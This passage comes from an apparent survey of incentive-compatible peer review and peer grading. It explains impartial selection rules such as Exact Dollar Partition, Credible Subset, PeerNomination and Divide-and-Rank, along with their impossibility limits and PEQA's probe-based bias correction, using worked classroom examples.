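| Carpenter and colleagues | Yes, with real output | An independent letter carrier |
| Balietti and colleagues | Yes, with their own images | A condition without competition, and outside raters |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Only within a game | Values supplied by the researchers |
| Puppe and Rollmann | No | Preferences supplied by the researchers |
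| Kube and Puppe | No | Preferences supplied by the researchers |

The experiments with assigned values or preferences identify false reports exactly, but they remove the judgement that makes reviewing difficult. The envelope and art experiments are closer to peer grading, and both found that people marked their rivals down. Neither involved course grades or a career, so their rates of misreporting may not apply in a classroom or at a conference.

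### Telling sabotage from favouritism, collusion and carelessness

Outside an experiment, the same report can have several explanations. Suppose student B ranks "D, A, E" instead of the honest "A, D, E". Under the Borda count A loses a point and B wins the prize. B may have done this to beat A, or to help D, who is a friend. The two may have agreed to rank each other's work highly, if D also reviews B, as happens here. Or B may simply have skimmed A's work. To distinguish these explanations, the teacher needs evidence from outside the ranking:

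| Explanation | What to expect | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a rival down | Low marks for close competitors | Whether the harshness disappears when there is no prize |
| Favouritism | High marks for friends and relatives | Who knows whom |
| Collusion | High marks in both directions | An outside judge's opinion of both pieces of work |
| Carelessness | Marks with little relation to quality | Whether the reviewer is just as inaccurate about work that poses no threat |

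Some misreporting is easier to detect from scores than from rankings, because a reviewer can inflate a friend's score without changing anyone else's, but can't move a friend up a ranking without moving someone else down. Other forms of collusion can't be detected from scores at all. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, and The Conversation reports that authors have used this to nominate accomplices, or themselves under secret accounts.

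Stelmakh and colleagues' test can separate manipulation from carelessness, since a random ranking neither helps nor hurts the reviewer who submits it, on average. It is worse at separating manipulation from sincere taste, because its guarantee against false alarms assumes that reviewers' honest errors are unrelated to their own work. A student who solved a problem geometrically because geometry seemed the better approach may also sincerely undervalue algebraic solutions. If those solutions belong to close rivals, the student's sincere ranking can look like manipulation.

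This problem is likely to be worse at conferences, where authors have often spent years on one approach. The test also assumes that papers are assigned to reviewers at random, or at least independently of what each reviewer has submitted, whereas conferences match them by expertise. Conferences' penalties for bad reviews offer little help, since CVPR's phrase "highly irresponsible" fits neglect as well as malice.

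A conference could look for sabotage by comparing the scores a paper received from competing authors with those from reviewers who had submitted nothing. But when a conference requires authors to review, reviewers without submissions make up a smaller share of the committee.

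## Impartial rules and what they cost

An organiser who can't tell which reports are false can still prevent false reports from helping the people who make them. Under an impartial rule, student B's report may affect whether somebody else wins, but never whether B does. Such rules exist even for prizes and full rankings. They lose some accuracy, mainly because they have to ignore some reports and share out places in ways that don't always match the quality of the work.

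### The partition rule

Most impartial rules build on the partition rule, which works as follows:

1. Split the participants into groups.
2. Give each group a fixed number of prizes.
3. Judge each submission only by reports from outside its group.
4. Award each group's prizes to its best submissions.

Suppose the teacher has two prizes for the five students and gives one to the group {A, B} and one to the group {C, D, E}.

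| Submission | Scores from outside the group | Average of those scores | Average of all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| B | 7, 8, 8 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| C | 7 | 7.00 | 6.33 |
| D | 5, 4 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| E | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

B and C win, although A and B would win under the plain mean. A loses because the rule doesn't count the 9 from B, who is in A's group. If B changed that 9 to a 0, the result would be the same. B's scores for D and E still count, but they only affect who wins in the other group.

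The rule discards five of the fifteen scores here. A teacher can avoid most of this waste by forming the groups first and then assigning everyone work from other groups. But in a class of five, C, D and E would still have only two possible reviewers each.

Fixed quotas are harder to fix, because A and B must compete for a single prize if they are in the same group. There are ten ways to split the class into a pair and a group of three. In six, A and B are in different groups and both win, but in the other four only one of them does. If D and E form the pair, D wins a prize with the fourth-best work in the class.

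### Letting reviewers set the quotas

Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, let the scores determine how many prizes each group gets. Their rule, Exact Dollar Partition, gives every reviewer an imaginary dollar to divide among the submissions they read:

1. Split the n participants into groups of nearly equal size, and have everyone review work from other groups.
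2. Scale each reviewer's scores so that they add up to one dollar.
3. Add up the money that each group receives. With k prizes, the group's quota is

   quota = k × (dollars received by the group) / n

4. Use a lottery to round the quotas to whole numbers, so that the rule awards exactly k prizes and each group gets its quota on average.
5. In each group, give the prizes to the submissions that received the most money.

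Reviewers can't change their own group's quota because their whole dollar always goes to other groups.

Aziz and colleagues illustrate the advantage of Exact Dollar Partition with 18 people in three groups of six, competing for six prizes. Everyone agrees that the best six are four members of the first group and two of the second. The partition rule gives each group two prizes, so it excludes two of the four and rewards two people in the third group who received no points. Under Exact Dollar Partition, the first group receives 12 dollars and the second receives 6, so the quotas are 4, 2 and 0, and the best six win.

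The rule needs at least three groups to adapt in this way. With two, each reviewer's whole dollar goes to the other group, so the quotas depend only on the sizes of the groups. In the five-student example, {A, B} would receive three dollars and {C, D, E} two, whatever the scores. The quotas would be 1.2 and 0.8, and the lottery would give A and B both prizes with 20% probability.

Without a lottery, the rule could not both be impartial and always award exactly k prizes. A reviewer can move money between the other groups, so the number of prizes a group receives must depend only on its own quota. Suppose three groups could each have a quota of 1.5. Without a lottery, each group's 1.5 must always round to 1 or always round to 2, so at least two of the groups round the same way. If those two have quotas of 1.5 and all other quotas are whole numbers, the rule awards one prize too many or one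 too few. An earlier version, Dollar Partition, sometimes selected more winners than planned.

Aziz and colleagues tested Exact Dollar Partition in simulations modelled on the NSF's trial, with 130 proposals in four groups. Reviewers' rankings followed a Mallows model in which each extra reversed pair halved a ranking's probability. On average, it selected 0.5% to 5% more of the best proposals than the partition rule, and its results varied less. Compared with a Borda count, it selected about one more undeserving proposal among 30 winners on average, and two more in the worst case. This loss seems small, especially since the simulated reviewers never manipulated the Borda count.

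Exact Dollar Partition can still make mistakes that fixed quotas would avoid. If one brilliant submission is in a group of weak ones, its scores may be high enough to earn the group a second prize, which then goes to a weak submission.

### Letting the number of winners vary

Impartiality is easier to achieve if the organiser doesn't insist on a fixed number of winners. Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, who criticised the NSF's scheme in *Impartial Peer Review*, proposed a rule called Credible Subset. With k prizes and m reviews per person, it works like this:

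1. Put the k submissions with the highest total scores into a pool.
2. Add everyone who would have reached the top k by giving zeros to all the work they reviewed. Call the number of these people p, which is never more than m.
3. With probability (k + p)/(k + m), draw k winners at random from the pool.
4. Otherwise, select nobody.

With two prizes in the five-student example, A and B are in the pool from the start. C joins them because C could have overtaken both by giving them zeros. D and E stay out because they could not have reached the top two. The rule draws winners with probability (2 + 1)/(2 + 3), or 60%. If it does, each student in the pool has a two-thirds chance of winning, so each has a 40% chance overall.

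In general, the chance of winning for someone in the pool is

(k + p)/(k + m) × k/(k + p) = k/(k + m)

Because p cancels, nobody gains by changing the size of the pool. Nobody can get into the pool by lying either, since it already includes everyone who could have reached the top k that way.

Oddly, Credible Subset is most likely to select nobody when the result is clearest. If no one outside the top k could have got in by lying, p is 0 and the chance of no winners is m/(k + m). With 30 prizes and nine reviews per person, that is 23%, and more reviews would raise it. Aziz and colleagues found that the rule performs about as well as the Borda count when it does select winners. But few funders could accept that risk of funding nothing, and always drawing winners would make the rule manipulable again.

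PeerNomination, which Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2023), in *PeerNomination*, developed, judges every submission separately. If the organiser wants about k winners out of n, each reviewer nominates that same fraction of the m submissions they read:

nominations per reviewer = m × k/n

If this is not a whole number, the reviewer nominates the next submission in their order with a probability equal to the fractional part. A submission wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it.

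In the five-student example, the formula gives 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, so each student nominates their first choice and has a 20% chance of also nominating their second. A gets nominations from B and C, and B from D and E, so both always win. C has one nomination from A and wins if E also nominates C, which happens 20% of the time. D needs two second-choice nominations and wins 4% of the time. The teacher may need a third prize, or very occasionally a fourth.

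B's nominations can't affect whether B wins, because another student's win never takes a place from B. But if the organiser divides a fixed budget among however many people win, B again gains by keeping others from winning, as in the art experiment by Balietti and colleagues.

Disagreement makes the number of winners hard to predict. Suppose three people compete for one prize, and each comes first in one ranking and second in another. Each then wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others, so all three win 30% of the time and nobody wins 4% of the time. The organiser can adjust the number of nominations to get the right number of winners on average, but must do so before seeing the reports so that reviewers can't influence the adjustment.

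Lev and colleagues also developed a version that gives less weight to reviewers who disagree with others. Reviewers can normally manipulate such weights. Suppose B and C both review A's work, and C gave B's work its lowest score. B could misreport the score for A's work to make C look unreliable, so that C's score for B counts less. Lev and colleagues prevent this by not allowing anyone to review the same work as a person they review, so C could not review both A and B. One way to arrange this is to divide the class in half and have each half review only the other half's work.

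Their simulations had 120 people, about 25 winners and nine reviews each. When 40% of reviewers tended to reverse the true order, the weighted version selected 34% more of the best submissions than Exact Dollar Partition did with the same number of winners. With accurate reviewers, Exact Dollar Partition did slightly better. This comparison assigned reviews in a way that does not guarantee that the weighted version is impartial. Separate runs with an assignment that does guarantee impartiality gave, if anything, slightly better results.

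### Producing a full ranking

Impartiality is more demanding when every place matters, since a reviewer must not be able to move their own work up even by one place. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, had in mind the order of authors on a scientific paper and job applicants who assess one another. They study three rules:

- **Naive-Bipartite** splits people randomly into two halves. Each half ranks the other, and the final ranking alternates between the two lists.
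- **Committee** picks some people at random to rank everyone else. The other committee members decide where each member belongs, and the member gets the nearest of several places reserved for them.
- **k-Partite** has each of k groups rank everybody. A lottery usually puts a person where one of the other groups placed them, but sometimes puts them somewhere more or less random.

Alternating between two lists can produce a badly wrong ranking in a small class. With the groups {A, B} and {C, D, E}, the outside scores rank B ahead of A in the first group and C, D, E in that order in the second. If the larger group takes first, third and fifth place, the final ranking is C, B, D, A, E. A finishes fourth despite having the highest average in the class.

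Kahng and colleagues prove that no impartial rule can always place everyone close to where the Borda count would. They construct a case in which everyone is almost tied, so that a tiny change in the ranking one person submits moves that person from first place to last under Borda. Under an impartial rule, this change cannot affect the person's own placement, so in at least one of the two situations the rule has at least a 50% chance of misplacing the person by about half the length of the list.

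Such a case is a poor guide to ordinary use, since people who are almost tied don't deserve very different places. Kahng and colleagues therefore ask whether slightly different rankings would have justified each person's place, and prove that k-Partite passes this test in large groups. For n people, the theorem bounds both the chance of failure and the size of the change in the rankings by 4/k, where k is roughly the cube root of n/ln n, so the bound reaches 10% only when nearly 900,000 people take part.

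The rules did much better in simulations with 8 to 40 people. All three produced rankings that agreed with the reviewers' rankings almost as often as the best possible ranking did, though k-Partite's results varied the most. Everyone in these simulations ranked everyone else, which is impractical in a large class.

### Conflicts of interest and expertise

Conferences can't simply divide people at random, because a paper may have several authors and an author may have several papers. If two co-authors are in different groups, one of them can review papers that compete with their joint work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, handle this with a procedure called Divide-and-Rank:

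1. Link every author to their papers, and find the clusters of people and papers with a direct or indirect connection.
2. Combine whole clusters into two sides of similar size.
3. Have each side review the other side's papers.
4. Rank the two sides' papers separately, then merge the lists at regular intervals.

Merging rankings does less harm at a large conference than in a class of five. If 10,000 papers are split at random into two equal sides and each side is ranked correctly, merging the two rankings typically moves a paper near a 25% acceptance line by about 40 places.

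Xu and colleagues checked whether a suitable division exists for the 489 papers submitted to ICLR in 2017. The 1,417 authors and their papers formed 253 clusters, the largest of which contained 133 papers. Excusing the 50 most prolific authors from reviewing reduced the largest cluster to 18 papers, which would have given the organisers much more freedom in choosing a division.

That solution conflicts with the rules that conferences have since adopted, because ICLR now requires the most reviewing from its most prolific authors. ICLR's largest cluster contained 27% of papers in 2017 and 30% in 2018. But the 2027 conference may be more than 60 times the size of the 2018 one, so we can't tell from these early figures whether an even split is still possible.

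Dividing the reviewers also prevents some experts from reviewing the papers they know most about. Xu and colleagues measured expertise by comparing the text of each 2018 submission with the reviewers' publications. The average match between papers and their reviewers fell by 11% under Divide-and-Rank. Splitting the reviewers at random lowered it by nearly as much, so the loss seems to come from halving the pool of reviewers rather than from keeping co-authors together.

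Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, looked for divisions that preserve as much expertise as possible. They mostly assume that each person has one paper. Suppose three people are in a circle, where each is the only expert on the next person's work. Any division into two groups puts at least two of them together, so at least one of the three expert reviews is lost. More generally, when each person reviews k papers, the share of expertise that two groups can guarantee to keep is at most

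(k + 1) / (2k + 1)

Dhull and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees two thirds for one review and 57% for three, whereas a random split into halves guarantees only 50%.

Losses on real data are much smaller than in the worst case. On the ICLR 2018 papers, with one author and one review per paper, an algorithm that breaks such circles at their weakest link lost less than 1% of the expertise, while random halves lost less than 20%. With the conference's real authorship and three reviews per paper, a version of the algorithm lost 11.7%, or 8.9% after excusing the 53 most prolific authors. All these figures measure similarity between texts, so the differences in review quality may not be as large.

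If each person has one paper and each paper gets k reviews, an organiser can keep all the expertise by using 2k + 1 groups instead of two. Three reviews per paper would require seven groups. The organiser must decide on each group separately, so with more groups, more good work may miss out because it happened to be in a strong group. Choosing groups by expertise could also create strong and weak groups, but Dhull and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' actual review scores.

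### Whether scores or rankings matter here

All these rules can work with either kind of report, some of them after a simple conversion:

| Rule | Reports it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partition rule | Scores, rankings or nominations | A fixed number of winners |
| Exact Dollar Partition | Scores, or points based on rankings | A fixed number of winners |
| Credible Subset | Scores, or points based on rankings | A fixed number of winners, or none |
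| PeerNomination | Nominations, which reviewers can base on either | A varying number of winners |
| The rules of Kahng and colleagues | Rankings or pairwise comparisons | A full ranking |
| Divide-and-Rank | Rankings or scores | A full ranking |

The choice between scores and rankings makes no difference to impartiality, because each rule limits how a report can affect its author's own result, whatever form the report takes. Xu and colleagues chose rankings because they have advantages when reviewers are inconsistent, but also extend Divide-and-Rank to scores without weakening its guarantee. The usual arguments about whether scores or rankings are more accurate still apply. Exact Dollar Partition also discards some of the information in scores, since a reviewer who gives each of three submissions a 9 has the same effect as one who gives each of them a 3.

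### What no impartial rule can do

Better design can't remove all of these costs. Holzman and Moulin studied a single prize that must always go to someone, with each person nominating one other. They proved that no impartial rule without a lottery can meet both of these requirements:

- Someone whom everyone else nominates always wins.
- Someone whom nobody nominates never wins.

With three people, no impartial rule can meet the first requirement. Suppose Ann nominates Ben, Ben nominates Cleo and Cleo nominates Ann. Somebody must win, say Ann. If Ann nominates Cleo instead of Ben, both of the others have nominated Cleo, so Cleo should win. But impartiality requires that Ann still wins, because only her own nomination has changed. The same argument applies if Ben or Cleo wins instead. With four or more people, an impartial rule can meet either requirement but not both.

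In 2011, Noga Alon, Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz showed that impartial rules do worse if people may nominate nobody. Suppose Ann and Ben nominate each other and the rule picks Ann. If Ben withdraws his nomination, he must still lose, so Ann wins with no nominations while Ben has one. So an impartial rule without a lottery can't guarantee that the winner has even a small fraction of the highest number of nominations.

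Impartial rules can do better when they use a lottery. In a rule proposed by Alon and colleagues, a coin toss puts each person in one of two groups, and the winner is the member of the first group with the most nominations from the second. The most popular person has a 50% chance of being in the first group, and each of that person's supporters then has a 50% chance of being in the second. On average, the winner therefore has at least a quarter of the highest number of nominations.

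Fischer and Max Klimm later raised this guarantee to one half. Their rule goes through people in random order, keeps a provisional winner, and counts each person's nominations from people earlier in the order. A newcomer replaces the provisional winner if the newcomer's count is at least as high. This comparison leaves out the provisional winner's own nomination, so nobody's nomination counts against them while they can still win. The final winner always has at least as many nominations as the most popular person received from people earlier in the order, and that number is on average half of the most popular person's total.

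No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the highest number anyone received. When Ann and Ben nominate each other, at least one of them, say Ben, has at most a 50% chance of winning. If Ben withdraws his nomination of Ann, he becomes the only nominee, but his chance stays the same because the rule is impartial.

These are worst-case guarantees for one prize, and the losses in the simulations above were far smaller. An organiser with several prizes can't simply run a one-prize rule repeatedly. Aziz and colleagues show that a participant may then gain by helping a very strong rival win the first prize, which removes the rival from the competition for the second.

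Rankings have similar limits. We might want the final order to put one paper above another whenever everyone who read both prefers the first. Xu and colleagues point out that this can be impossible even when reviewers are honest. One reviewer may prefer paper 1 to paper 2, another paper 2 to paper 3, and a third paper 3 to paper 1. If nobody else compared these pairs, no order agrees with all three.

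Divide-and-Rank therefore meets a weaker requirement. If every reviewer who read papers from both of two sets prefers those in the first, the final order must place a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever at least one reviewer compared the two directly.

When everybody ranks every paper, the Borda count respects every unanimous preference. But Xu and colleagues prove that no rule without a lottery can respect them all if each reviewer has even one paper whose place they can't influence. With two papers this is easy to see, because a reviewer who can't move one of them can't move the other either. Xu and colleagues also suspect, but have not proved, that even the weaker requirement conflicts with impartiality unless the organiser divides the reviewers and papers into separate parts.

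### Why impartial reviewers may not try

A reviewer whose report can't affect their own result can be honest without losing anything, but can also be careless. *HirePeer*, by Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues, examined how people respond to impartial rules in a setting that resembles hiring.

In the first experiment, 170 online workers corrected a product review and then ranked it among eight. The review deserved sixth place, and workers earned a bonus if it finished in the top five. Workers who read nothing about impartiality ranked it 4.3 on average. Those who read that their ranking would not affect their own item's final place ranked it 5.5. Telling workers that an impartial algorithm would prevent them from cheating made no significant difference. An organiser who adopts an impartial rule should therefore explain what it means for the participants. But these workers ranked their own work,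 so the experiment measured self-promotion and did not test whether people mark down rivals.

In a second experiment, two groups of 50 workers wrote advice for newcomers and then compared pairs of other people's entries. Workers whose entries ranked in the top ten received bonuses. One group read the explanation that had worked best, and the researchers used impartial rules to combine that group's comparisons. They used the ordinary Kemeny–Young method for the other group, then measured how well each ranking agreed with judges who had no stake in the result.

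| Instructions | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of impartiality | Kemeny–Young | 96.6% |
| Explanation of impartiality | Naive-Bipartite | 88.8% |
| Explanation of impartiality | Committee | 80.4% |
| Explanation of impartiality | k-Partite | 78.3% |

The impartial rules lost more accuracy here than they could have saved by preventing lies, because the workers who had a reason to lie still produced an almost perfect ranking. Each of them compared only 50 randomly chosen pairs, which probably gave them little chance to harm a close rival.

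Kotturi and colleagues suspect that reduced effort explains part of the loss. Workers who read the explanation were less likely to believe that their effort affected their own place (their median answer was 2 out of 7, compared with 4 for those who did not read it). But the researchers did not measure how carefully anyone reviewed, and Naive-Bipartite also ignores about three quarters of the comparisons, which alone could explain the loss. If effort is the problem, the organiser can reward accurate reviewing separately.

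### Friends and enemies

Impartiality does not prevent lying when reviewers also care who else wins, and the partition rule can make favouritism easier. In the earlier division, C won the second group's prize with an average of 7, and D had 4.5. If B is D's friend and gives D a 10 instead of a 4, D's average rises to 7.5 and D wins. Under the plain mean, the same lie would leave D on 6.67, well behind A and B. B's score has more effect under the partition rule because fewer scores count. The teacher can prevent this lie by putting B and D in the same group, where neither can help the other, as Aziz and colleagues suggest for people who might collude.

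The approach requires the organiser to know who is friends with whom. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, show how much depends on this knowledge. In their model, an organiser wants to give one grant to somebody who needs it. The participants all know who is needy, but the organiser doesn't. Each participant most wants the grant to go to themselves, then to a friend, then to a neutral person, and last to an enemy, regardless of need.

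If the organiser knows which pairs of participants are neutral towards each other, they can judge each person only by reports from people who are neutral towards that person. This always finds a needy person, if there is one, as long as every two participants have someone who is neutral towards both.

A rule can also use reports from enemies, because someone has no reason to lie about their enemies' needs if one of those enemies will get the grant either way. Bloch and colleagues arrange this by naming a fallback recipient and asking only that person's enemies for reports. Their rule always finds a needy person, if there is one, when every two of the other participants have a common enemy among the people reporting.

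If the organiser doesn't know the relationships, no rule can both keep everyone honest and always find a needy person when there are at least four participants. The proof for four people compares two situations:

- In the first, only person 1 is needy, and persons 1 and 2 are enemies.
- In the second, only person 4 is needy, and persons 3 and 4 are enemies.

All other pairs are neutral. In the first situation, the grant must go to person 1. If person 1 falsely reports the second situation, their own chance can't change, so they still get the grant. If person 2 then does the same, person 1 must still get it, because person 2 would otherwise have hurt an enemy by lying. In the second situation, the grant must go to person 4, and by the same argument it must still go to person 4 if persons 4 and 3 falsely report the first. But both cases now have the same four reports, so the rule would have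 to give the grant to two different people.

Bloch and colleagues therefore compare two rules that keep people honest but sometimes give the grant to the wrong person. One draws a participant at random and gives the grant to one of their friends, a needy one if possible. The other draws two candidates at random and lets everyone else vote between them. If each person has a 30% chance of being needy, a pure lottery finds a needy recipient 30% of the time. The vote finds one at most 51% of the time, while the friend rule finds one 83% of the time if the person drawn has five friends. The friend rule can thus work better than a vote, because a person with several friends, some needy and some not, has no reason to misreport which of them need the grant.

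## Checking reviewers and rewarding accuracy

An impartial rule removes student B's incentive to lie about A's work, but it doesn't give B a reason to read it. To reward careful reports, an organiser needs something to compare them with. The other reviewers' reports are the easiest standard to obtain. Staff grades are a better standard, but they take staff time.

### A bonus for matching the consensus

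In astronomy, panels of five or six people usually decide who gets telescope time. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, complained that some astronomers repeatedly avoid this work, or do it so badly that nobody asks them again. They proposed that applicants rank one another's proposals instead. The organiser merges the rankings into one list and moves an applicant's proposal up if their ranking was close to the merged one. The US National Science Foundation adopted the idea for the 2013 trial on sensors and sensing systems that Naghizadeh and Liu analysed.

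The bonus deters lying only if it is large. Under the Borda count, A and B tie with 5 points each, and B can win by ranking "D, A, E" instead of the honest "A, D, E". Suppose the teacher adds w points for a ranking that fully matches the merged list, and proportionally fewer if some pairs are reversed. If B is honest, both leaders get the full bonus and still tie. If B lies, one of B's three pairs conflicts with the merged list, so B finishes with 5 + 2w/3. A finishes with 4 + w, if a tie in the merged list counts as a match. B still wins unless w is at least 3, which is the average number of Borda points per submission in this class. A bonus that large would affect the final order about as much as the quality of the work does.

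A reward for agreement also encourages reviewers to guess what others will report. Suppose a reviewer reads one daring proposal, X, and two routine ones, Y and Z, and prefers them in the order X, Y, Z, but expects the others to rank X last. The honest ranking would then disagree with the merged list on two of the three pairs, while reporting Y, Z, X would match it exactly. If every reviewer likes X but expects the others not to, and all report Y, Z, X, then X finishes last and everyone collects the full bonus. Olckers and Walsh likewise object that a reviewer who expects a biased consensus may copy the bias.

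Critics may therefore worry that such a bonus favours safe work. Reviewers would mark down unusual proposals, and applicants who foresaw this would stop writing them. One reply is that a traditional panel also produces only a consensus, perhaps an equally cautious one, since this kind of review has no objectively right answer, as Merrifield and Saari stress. But panel members don't improve their own chances by agreeing with each other.

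A better reply is that reviewers can copy the consensus only if they can predict it. A reviewer who knows nothing about the others' opinions has no better guide to the consensus than their own opinion. The consensus on proposals does seem hard to predict, except at the extremes. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial in which applicants' rankings showed some correlation with the regular committee's grades, and the two agreed about the weakest proposals. The trial did not include the committee's favourites. ALMA's reviewers agreed on the order of two proposals only slightly more often than chance. However, when the consensus is this hard to predict, a bonus for matching it also depends heavily on luck.

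An organiser can instead ask authors how useful the reviews were. In *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022), lead investigators rated 73% of the comments they received as helpful, and rated comments from students about as highly as those from senior researchers. Asking authors doesn't penalise reviewers for unusual opinions, but authors may prefer flattering comments to accurate ones.

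### Secret probes and the PEQA rule

Staff grades remove the need to guess the consensus, provided that staff grade accurately. Chakraborty and colleagues use them in a rule called PEQA (Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance), which they designed for competitive reviewers:

1. Staff secretly grade a few submissions, the probes.
2. Each student reviews an even number of submissions, half of them probes, without knowing which are which.
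3. The rule estimates each student's bias as the average gap between the student's scores and the staff's grades on the probes. It estimates reliability from how much those gaps vary:

   bias b̂ = average of (student's score − staff grade)

   reliability τ̂ = (number of probes − 1) / Σ (student's score − staff grade − b̂)²

4. It subtracts each reviewer's bias from their other scores and takes a weighted average, in which the expected class average μ₀ also counts as an opinion:

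   ŝᵢ = [√γ₀ μ₀ + Σⱼ √τ̂ⱼ (zᵢⱼ − b̂ⱼ)] / [√γ₀ + Σⱼ √τ̂ⱼ]

5. Students see their scores and may request a regrade, in which case staff assign the true grade.
6. Each reviewer earns a performance score for making the results more accurate. For each submission, this is a constant times

   (error without this reviewer)² − (error with this reviewer)²

The symbols are those of the PG1 model.

Suppose student B reviews A's work and two probes, which staff have graded 6 and 8. B would honestly score A's work 9 and the probes 6.5 and 7.5.

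| What B does | Scores for the probes | Estimated bias | Score for A | Corrected score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 6.5 and 7.5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Takes 2 points off everything | 4.5 and 5.5 | −2 | 7 | 9 |
| Takes 5 points off everything | 1.5 and 2.5 | −5 | 4 | 9 |
| Takes 2 points off A only | 6.5 and 7.5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In the second row, the gaps are −1.5 and −2.5, so the estimated bias is −2 and the rule adds 2 points back to B's score for A. B therefore gains nothing by marking everyone down, however harshly, but can still lower A's grade by marking down only A. PEQA therefore depends on B being unable to tell A's work from a probe.

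If B can't tell probes from ordinary submissions, B can't be sure what effect a targeted lie will have. Suppose B reviews two of each and takes 2 points off one of the four at random. Half the time, an ordinary submission loses 2 points. Otherwise, the lie lands on a probe and lowers B's estimated bias by 1, so both ordinary submissions gain a point after the correction. Before weighting, the average effect on B's classmates is zero.

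#### Why regrading makes noise unattractive

When authors can have low scores regraded, a competitive reviewer who reviews carelessly to harm rivals will, on average, raise their scores instead. Suppose a submission deserves a 7, and careless reviewing is equally likely to produce an 8 or a 6. The author keeps the 8 but has the 6 regraded to a 7, so the average result is 7.5. With errors of 2 points instead of 1, the average would be 8.

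The square roots in the formula preserve this effect. Weighting reviewers by reliability itself, as a statistician would, could make the rule nearly ignore a very careless reviewer, and extra noise from that reviewer could then stop helping rivals. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, among weighted averages, only weights proportional to the square root of reliability reward careful reviewing no matter how small the performance score is. These weights are somewhat less accurate. In the paper's simulations with five equally reliable reviewers, the squared error was roughly 25% larger than under the most accurate weighting.

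#### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 assumes that student i wants to maximise

uᵢ = own total − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (student j's total)

where a total is the score for a student's work plus the performance score, and wᵢⱼ measures how much i minds j's success. If each student's weights add up to at most 1, two things hold whatever the other reviewers do:

- Adding a constant bias to every score does not change the reviewer's expected result.
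- More reliable reviewing always improves it.

No aggregation rule can keep competitive reviewers honest by itself, but PEQA also uses staff grades. Even with those grades, it doesn't reward honest reviewers more than reviewers with a constant bias, though it does make that bias harmless.

The theorem needs several strong assumptions: staff know the true grades of the probes, students know the true grades of their own work, and reviewers apply the same bias and care to every submission. The last fails if students recognise the probes or mark down only strong work. If B takes 2 points off the better probe and off A's work but scores the weaker probe honestly, the estimated bias is only −1, and A's corrected score is 8 instead of 9. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using strong and weak probes to estimate separate biases for strong and weak work.

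The result about careful reviewing also seems less secure than the one about bias. If nobody requests a regrade, the published algorithm treats the assigned score as the true one. Suppose a careless reviewer raises a submission's score from the 7 it deserves to an 8. The author doesn't complain, so the algorithm credits that reviewer with correcting a one-point error. The proof assumes that the measured accuracy of the score computed without a reviewer doesn't depend on what that reviewer did, but here it does.

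Theorem 1 also assumes that careful reviewing takes no effort. For when it does, Chakraborty and colleagues modify the performance score to compensate students for their classmates' success. Reviewing with the socially best amount of care is then a Nash equilibrium. But the modification doesn't change anyone's place in the class, so it gives no added incentive to a student who cares only about rank.

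#### The classroom trial

Chakraborty and colleagues tried PEQA with students on a programming course in India. One session of 42 students used PEQA, and another of 27 used the median with no performance score. In each of three rounds, each student graded five anonymous classmates' answers to part of a class quiz. In the PEQA session, two of those five sets of answers were probes. Payment depended on how students' totals ranked, as in a course graded on a curve. The top quarter earned 650 rupees, and the other quarters earned 450, 250 and 50. The instructor also graded everything.

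| | Median | PEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27 | 42 |
| Average under-marking, round 1 | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Average under-marking, round 2 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Average under-marking, round 3 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong final scores, round 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Regrading requests | 4 | 3 |

The percentages are shares of the available marks on questions eligible for regrading. Students were essentially honest until the last round, then marked their classmates down by about a sixth. They may have been retaliating for earlier low scores, which they had seen, or they may have realised that nobody could retaliate any more.

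PEQA's final scores were nevertheless correct for all but one sub-quiz, which was off by half a point. The number of sub-quizzes it scored is 41 in the paper's introduction and 42 in its results. The median scored 4 of 27 sub-quizzes too low. Chakraborty and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07.

PEQA corrected the scores after grading but did not make students more honest, since they under-marked by nearly the same amount in both sessions. When the researchers treated two of each student's five sub-quizzes in the median session as probes and subtracted the estimated bias, all the errors disappeared, even though they still used the median. The trial is good evidence for correcting bias with probes, but it doesn't show that the weights or the performance score help. It was also a poor test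 of effort, because students graded questions with clear right answers in a supervised laboratory.

### How much staff have to grade

In theory, PEQA can work with very few probes. If each student reviews four submissions, staff need to grade only three to use as probes. But in a class of 300, each probe would go to 200 students while every other submission went to two or three, so students who compared notes would soon recognise the probes. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that staff write extra probes with known mistakes, which need no grading.

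*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* proposes three other schemes, which give students a review grade based on their accuracy. In the one-level scheme, staff grade some submissions at random. A student who reviewed one of these is compared with staff, and everyone else is compared with their fellow reviewers. If p is the probability of a comparison with staff, the expected penalty is proportional to

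(1 − p)(score − other reviewers' average)² + p(score − true grade)²

Suppose everybody gives full marks, 10, to a submission that deserves a 6, and p is 50%. The best response is 8, halfway between 10 and 6. If everyone switches to 8, the best response becomes 7, then 6.5, and so on towards 6. Any chance of a staff check has this effect if reviewing takes no effort.

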